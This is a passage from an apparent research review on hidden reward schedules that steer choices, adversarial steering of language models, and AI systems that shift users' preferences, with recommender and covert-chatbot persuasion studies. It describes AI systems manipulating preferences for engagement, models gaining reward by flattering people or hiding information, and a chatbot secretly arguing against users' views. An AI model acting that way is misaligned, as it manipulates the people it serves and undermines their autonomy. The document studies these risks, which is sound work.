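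A second adversary's objective was to make the two players' total earnings equal. It also built trust with high repayments at first, but later repaid in proportion to what the participant invested. The method can therefore benefit participants or exploit them, depending on the objective its designer chooses.

### Changed choices, not necessarily changed values

In the two-option task, people wanted to find as many rewards as possible, and no result suggests that this changed. The schedules affected participants' beliefs about where the rewards were, or perhaps just their habits. A participant who chose the target 90 times may have had the same preferences as before, placing the same value on a cent and on each option.

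One way to test for a change in values would be to end the schedule, tell participants that both options now pay equally, and see whether they still prefer the target. Neither programme reports such a test. Even this test would provide little evidence about lasting changes in preferences, such as those that years of persuasion or recommendations might produce.

Participants also had little reason to check the other option carefully, because a wrong choice cost them at most 1 cent. With more at stake, they might explore more, which would make rewards harder to hide. But the tasks lasted only 100 choices, and an online platform could observe the same person for years.

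Shani-Narkiss and colleagues suggest that 69.8% is a lower bound on what RaCaS could achieve, because they chose several of its settings arbitrarily. That is plausible for this task. They also say the effect may shrink outside the laboratory, where people have other options and get rewards that the principal does not control.

### The same method on language models

*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied Dezfouli and colleagues' method to four large language models. The researchers told each model that it was a space explorer looking for gold coins on planet X or planet Y. Before every choice, the prompt listed the results of the model's earlier trips. The researchers first recorded choices when each planet gave a reward 25% of the time at random, then trained a separate network and adversary for each model, always with planet X as the target.

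| Model | Target choices with random rewards | Target choices with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

Three of the four models were much easier to steer than people. With random rewards, they explored briefly, settled on one planet once it had given a reward, and rarely switched, even after many failures. GPT-4's 57% averages runs in which it almost always chose X and runs in which it almost always chose Y. The adversary only had to make sure that choosing X was rewarded first and often enough. It could then use up the rewards on Y, and the models would rarely see them. GPT-3.5 switched more often after failures, as people do, and its share of target choices was similar to theirs.

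The same stubbornness did not make all the models easy to exploit in the trust game. An adversary that maximised its own earnings made an average of 273 units from people and 377 from GPT-3.5, which kept investing despite low repayments. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that they earned more than the adversary. Gemini-1.5 also earned slightly more, with 224 units to the adversary's 205. A model's result in one task is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone could exploit it in another.

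Newer models have shown the same rigidity in the two-option task, though without an adversary. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, ran GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek 200 times each under several settings. With equal rewards and the least random setting, the models chose one option at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. They switched after 3% to 9% of unrewarded choices. Making their output more random made them switch more often, but some models also gave more invalid answers.

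An adversary could presumably exploit this, but Wang and colleagues did not test that. They also limited each answer to a single token, so the models could not reason in writing before choosing. A model that can write out its reasoning might notice that it has hardly tried the other planet.

### Detecting a schedule that steers

If a hidden schedule changes how people respond to rewards, an auditor might find traces of it in their behaviour. *Attractor Inversion* (2026), by George, Iyer and colleagues, proposes such an audit, based on a reanalysis of the two-option and go/no-go tasks. The researchers replaced the large network with one with only four internal units to see how its preferences change.

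When someone keeps choosing the same option without reward, the fitted network's preference for that option drifts until it settles at a value called a fixed point. For one option in the two-option task, this fixed point was −0.24 in ordinary play and 1.11 under the adversary. Read as log-odds of choosing the option again, these values correspond to probabilities of 44% and 75%. People facing the adversary seemed to keep choosing the option through long unrewarded stretches that would normally have made them more likely to switch.

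The companion version of *Attractor Inversion* reports that the fixed points for rewarded choices did not shift significantly ($p=0.396$). This fits the adversary's tactics, since the adversary has few rewards to give and depends on people staying with the target after choosing it and getting no reward.

The fixed point could shift even if people still learn in the same way. Someone who has found that unrewarded stretches on the target always end will sensibly wait out the next one, and a small network fitted to those choices could show a new fixed point.

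Fixed points can also make an effect look larger than it was. For no-go trials, the fixed point went from −2.81 to 1.32. If these values are read as log-odds, the probability of pressing the key would rise from 6% to 79%, yet participants made only about two more errors in 350 trials. The fixed point is where the network would end up if no-go shapes kept appearing, but the real task mixed them with nine times as many go shapes.

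George and colleagues also say that an auditor can predict who is susceptible before any steering begins. A person's baseline fixed point correlated with susceptibility at −0.60, and the 36% of people who resisted the adversary had been close to indifferent at baseline. However, the slope was −0.86 log-odds per unit of log-odds, which suggests that "susceptibility" means the change from baseline. If so, a negative correlation is to be expected, because people who start unusually low have more room to rise. The slope would be −1 if people's final values were unrelated to their baselines.

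The proposed audit fits a small network to each user's recorded choices, calculates the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flags users whose fixed point drifts outside the normal range. To set that range, the auditor needs records from people who used the same product without being steered. A change in how often the product gives rewards could also move the fixed point even if it wasn't meant to steer anyone, so a flag would justify an investigation but could not establish intent.

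An auditor with access to the platform's records could test more directly, by checking whether rewards behind one option tend to appear just when the user is about to choose the other. Both RaCaS and the trained adversary would probably fail this test. The records would have to include uncollected rewards, which users can't supply because they never see them.

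## AI systems that change the preferences they are meant to serve

Hidden reward schedules changed people's choices, apparently without changing what they valued. An AI system that talks with someone every day, or picks what they watch, might also change what they value, which makes it hard to define what serving that person well means.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues model this problem as a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of a reinforcement learning task with several states. A DR-MDP adds the preference parameter $\theta$ and has five parts:

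$$\langle\mathcal S,\;\Theta,\;\mathcal A,\;\mathcal T,\;\{R_\theta\}\rangle.$$

The set of states is $\mathcal S$, the set of the AI system's actions is $\mathcal A$, and the set of possible values of the preference parameter is $\Theta$. The transition function $\mathcal T(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$ gives the probability of each next state and next parameter, so an action can change both. As before, $R_\theta$ is the reward of a person whose parameter is $\theta$, which covers everything that affects the person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions.

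### Ten evenings

Suppose a system chooses a person's entertainment for ten evenings. Their usual programmes are worth 1 an evening to them. The system could instead show them a new kind of programme. The first evening of it is worth 0, but it changes their preferences so that each later evening of it is worth 3. By their old preferences, those later evenings would still be worth 0. The usual programmes are worth 1 an evening under both the old and the new preferences.

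| | Total by the old preferences | Total by the new preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Usual programmes | 10 | 10 |
| New programmes | 0 | 27 |

No plan is best by both sets of preferences. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous. Treating $\theta$ as part of the state does not resolve the ambiguity, because someone still has to decide which $\theta$ to use in scoring each evening.

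A recommender system trained on clicks or viewing time settles the question by default. Each evening's data come from the person as they are that evening, so the system maximises the real-time reward

$$U_{\text{RT}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

In the example, this is 27 for the new programmes and 10 for the usual ones, so the system changes the person's preferences even though nobody asked it to.

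In the paper's example, Bob would at first rate being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once he believes them, he rates seeing more at 100. Over three or more periods, the real-time objective favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

### How far ahead the system looks

This objective favours influence when the later gains exceed the early loss. In the ten-evening example, two evenings would be enough. If the first evening's loss were 1,000, it would take 502 evenings. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible preference parameters and a change that cannot be undone. If the person's average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, the real-time objective favours influence over a long enough horizon, however large the initial loss.

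A shorter horizon removes this incentive but can create others. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because clickbait raises engagement immediately and makes users distrust the recommendations only later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this problem. A system with a short horizon also cannot learn useful tasks that take many steps, such as teaching a difficult concept.

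### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues define influence as a change in the probabilities of how a person's preferences will develop, compared with what they would be if the system did nothing. They then compare eight objectives a designer might choose.

| Objective | Preferences that score each period | Influence it permits | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at the time | Any that pays off later | No limit on what the system can do, but a high score may only reflect changed preferences |
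| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Any that the person approves of afterwards | As for real-time reward |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Any that serves the first preferences, including keeping them in place | Ignores a genuine change of mind |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had under inaction | Any that serves those preferences | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
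| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at the time | None | Often leaves little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the time, one step ahead | Any that pays immediately | No long-term planning |
| Privileged reward | A set that the designer considers correct | Any that serves the chosen set | Useful only if the designer chooses well |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Only what every set rates at least as highly as inaction | Often leaves only inaction |

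In the ten-evening example, real-time reward and final reward favour the new programmes. Privileged reward favours whichever programmes suit the chosen preferences, and the other five objectives favour keeping the usual ones.

Final reward gives a system even more freedom than real-time reward, because a person's early objections do not count. In Bob's case, it favours influence even over a single period. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people compare finished answers. A model can score well by flattering the person or hiding information, because the person judges the answer after it has had its effect.

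Under initial reward, the system gains nothing directly from changing how it is scored, but it can still have reason to influence a person's preferences. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and will draw him back in if he loses interest. Serving someone's initial preferences can also change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The system serves his original ambition by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, even though his new preferences rate that life at −10 per period.

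The researchers' own proposal is ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy qualifies only if its expected total is at least as high as that of inaction under every preference parameter the person could reach. Among the qualifying policies, the system picks one that it cannot improve under one parameter without making it worse under another. The new programmes do not qualify because their total by the old preferences is 0, compared with 10 for inaction. If the old preferences valued them at 1.2 an evening after the first, their totals would be 10.8 by the old preferences and 27 by the new ones, and ParetoUD would allow them.

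The researchers built these small examples to expose faults, so the examples prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The objectives fail even though the examples assume that the designer knows exactly what people value and how that changes, so better measurement of preferences would not be enough to solve the problem.

### Limits relative to a baseline

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and consider ParetoUD too likely to recommend doing nothing. They would let a system influence people up to a limit. If $\pi$ is the system's policy and $\pi_0$ a baseline policy, the gap at time $t$ is

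$$\Delta_t=d\bigl(\mathbb E_\pi[\theta_t],\,\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\bigr),$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. The gaps must add up to no more than a budget $B$, and no single gap may exceed $\delta_{\max}$.

In the ten-evening example, let $\theta$ be what the new programmes are worth to the person after the first evening. If the baseline is inaction, the gap is 3 on each of the last nine evenings, which uses 27 of the budget. But if friends would have introduced the person to the new programmes on the sixth evening anyway, the gap lasts only from the second evening to the sixth and uses 15. If the baseline is a friend who makes the introduction on the first evening, the gap is always 0. The system behaves the same way in all three cases.

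Kanwal and Tran let the choice of baseline depend on the setting. Minimal intervention may suit some systems, while a human tutor may be a better comparison for educational software. They acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient when people's existing preferences involve harm, such as addiction. Under that baseline, helping someone stop wanting a drug would use up the budget just as getting them addicted would.

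The formulas also have gaps. Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline at any moment. A gradual shift of 3 would break a limit of 2 just as a sudden one would. Because the formula compares expected values, a system that was equally likely to push someone's opinion up or down by the same amount would also pass both tests. Comparing whole distributions, as Carroll and colleagues do in their definition of influence, would fix the second problem. Kanwal and Tran offer their framework as a sketch and leave many such details open.

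### Manipulation or learning

Limiting the amount of change does not separate manipulation from ordinary learning. The ten evenings look like an education if the new programmes are operas and like exploitation if they are gambling shows, even though the numbers are the same. Carroll and colleagues also found that they could make influence seem desirable by changing an example's story without changing its mathematics. They suggest letting people's preferences apply directly to changes in their own preferences, which a DR-MDP can express only indirectly.

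Kanwal and Tran add four other constraints, some of which concern the kind of change:

- Epistemic integrity means that a system must not increase the expected error in the factual beliefs that shape someone's preferences. This would rule out converting Bob with false claims, but not a gambling habit that involves no false belief.
- Reflective endorsement means that the person must not reject what happened when they look back on it with their final preferences. A fully converted Bob would pass this test, so it has the same weakness as final reward.
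- Inner coherence limits conflict between someone's short-term wants and their longer-term goals and values.
- Empowerment means keeping a person's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

### Models and preferences that change together

In a DR-MDP the designer fixes the system's objective while the person changes. Generative models also change as people use them, because companies train new versions partly on outputs that users preferred. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a loop in which each affects the other:

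1. The model generates several candidate outputs.
2. Users pick one. They pick an output $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{\tau r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ measures how well its features match their preferences and $\tau$ how decisively they choose.
3. The company trains the next model on a mixture. A share $\eta$ consists of picked outputs, and the rest is reference data from outside the loop.
4. Users' preferences move a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs.

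If users choose among very many candidates, the probability that the model produces $x$ changes to

$$p_{t+1}(x)=(1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)+\eta\,\frac{p_t(x)\,e^{\tau r_t(x)}}{\sum_y p_t(y)\,e^{\tau r_t(y)}}.$$

Suppose a model draws in two unrelated styles. Users like both equally, but the model uses the first style 60% of the time. With $\tau=1$, $\beta=0.5$ and no reference data, users' choices make no difference in the first round. But users see more of the first style and begin to prefer it, and their choices then make it more common. The model uses it 78% of the time after five rounds and 99% after ten. If the model had started by using the first style 40% of the time, the second style would have taken over instead.

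Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, every possible output has an equilibrium in which the model produces only that output and users' preferences match it exactly. If no other output has the same features, this equilibrium is stable, so a model that starts close enough to producing only that output, with users' preferences close enough to its features, will eventually produce nothing else.

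Reference data can prevent this. If 90% of the training data in the example came from an even mix of the two styles, the first style's share would fall from 60% to 51% in one round and then settle at 50%. In general, the model and the preferences converge to a single equilibrium from any starting point if

$$\eta\,(L_p+2L_w)<1,\qquad L_p=2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}),\qquad L_w=2\tau e^{4\tau}.$$

This condition is much stricter than necessary. With $\tau=1$, it requires more than 99.7% reference data, but in the two-style example the even split is the only equilibrium if reference data make up more than a third of the data.

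The researchers tested the loop on image generators, with a program simulating the users. When the users started out preferring aeroplanes and the company used no reference data, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. Cats came to dominate when the users started out preferring cats. With 90% reference data, the ten kinds of image stayed close to equally common, whichever preference the users started with. These runs used $\tau=5$, for which the theorem allows only about one part in ten billion of generated data, so they are far outside what it guarantees.

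The experiments provide less evidence about changing preferences. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.01, which lets preferences move at most 18% of the way to a new position in 20 rounds. The simulated users also preferred aeroplanes from the beginning, so the model would have collapsed onto them even if the users' preferences had never changed.

A company can steer the loop with reference data, but has to pay for them. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks to each make up at least 8% of the images, and assumed that images of these four kinds were expensive to collect. When half the data were reference data, split evenly among the ten kinds, each round cost 41,000 and all four kinds fell short of 8%. Raising the share to 80% met the goal but cost 65,600. Their method met it for 44,043, using reference data for a third of the total. Nearly all of those reference data showed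 the four kinds, so they alone brought each kind to 8% of the images, whatever users picked.

### Users who push back

The simulated users never notice that their preferences are changing, but in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), users who notice their opinions drifting click less. Suppose that after each click, a user's opinion is 50% their original opinion, 20% their latest opinion and 30% the recommended content. If the original opinion is 0, the content is always at 1 and the user always clicks, their opinion settles at 0.375. If the user instead halves their chance of clicking whenever their opinion has drifted by 0.1 or more, they eventually almost stop clicking, and their opinion returns to 0.

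The model assumes that users' opinions revert when the influence stops and that users still want to keep their original opinions. A user whose preference parameter had really changed might see no reason to resist the influence.

Users can also try to retrain the system. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, considers people who decide sensibly whether to start watching something but not when to stop. If tempting videos hold them for 30 minutes and worthwhile ones for 10, an algorithm that maximises viewing time will keep recommending the tempting ones unless they refuse at least two thirds of them. Refusing means less enjoyment now but better recommendations later. Shirali proves that only users who look far enough ahead will find this worth doing, and that the algorithm draws the others towards its own objective. A button for signalling disinterest,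 even one that takes a little effort to use, can greatly reduce how far ahead users have to look.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

These models show what could happen if a system can change people's preferences, but not how easily it can. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a field experiment with 3,160 registered U.S. voters to test one way of changing preferences.

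Participants spent four weeks getting used to the researchers' chatbot. For the next eight weeks, the researchers secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about the same policy.

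| | Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | Shift in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect of 1 point on support for the payment has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so it could be zero. The larger set of questions used for the 0.034 figure gave a barely significant result.

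The effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the platform. But rarity is not the whole explanation, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 even among people who received the argument. People whose earlier conversations offered the most opportunities had more than twice as many conversations in which the chatbot tried to persuade them as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

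The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits the experiments in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), where AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, largely because the systems supplied more information faster. Timing may have widened the gap too, since Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. Among people who had an opening for the covert argument in the last 24 hours, its effect was 0.099, although this comparison is not randomised.

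People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. They did not send detectably fewer messages during the experiment. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people but also put more people off.

The chatbot in this experiment followed a fixed instruction, whereas Carroll and colleagues worry about systems with an incentive to change preferences. Nobody rewarded this chatbot for changing opinions, and it could not learn from experience which approaches worked. A system trained on engagement would change whichever preferences were easiest to change and most profitable afterwards, which might not include views on basic income.

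### What recommendation feeds do to opinions

Recommender systems are closer to the theory because companies train them on engagement. The strongest evidence that a deployed recommender can change opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In 2023 the researchers paid American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

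Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, negative views of Ukraine's president rose from 33% to 41%. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. In a summary for the University of St.Gallen, the researchers suggest that political identities may take more than a few weeks to shift.

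The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people who switched to it began to follow conservative activists. They kept following these activists after the algorithm was turned off, which may explain why turning it off did not reverse the change. This makes it harder to choose a baseline, because turning a system off does not show what someone would have thought if they had never used it. However, people had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups may also have differed in how open they were to persuasion.

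Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a copy of YouTube. In three of them, some participants got a balanced choice of political videos, while others got three out of four videos from the same side as the one they had just watched. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so this does not contradict the result from X.

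Experiments of this kind can also miss effects that spread through a whole platform. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that people felt worse about their political opponents after reading posts selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm than after reading posts from a chronological feed. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that changing people's feeds did not significantly affect such feelings in general. But an algorithm that rewards divisive posts may lead people to write more of them, and users who switch to a chronological feed will still see those posts.
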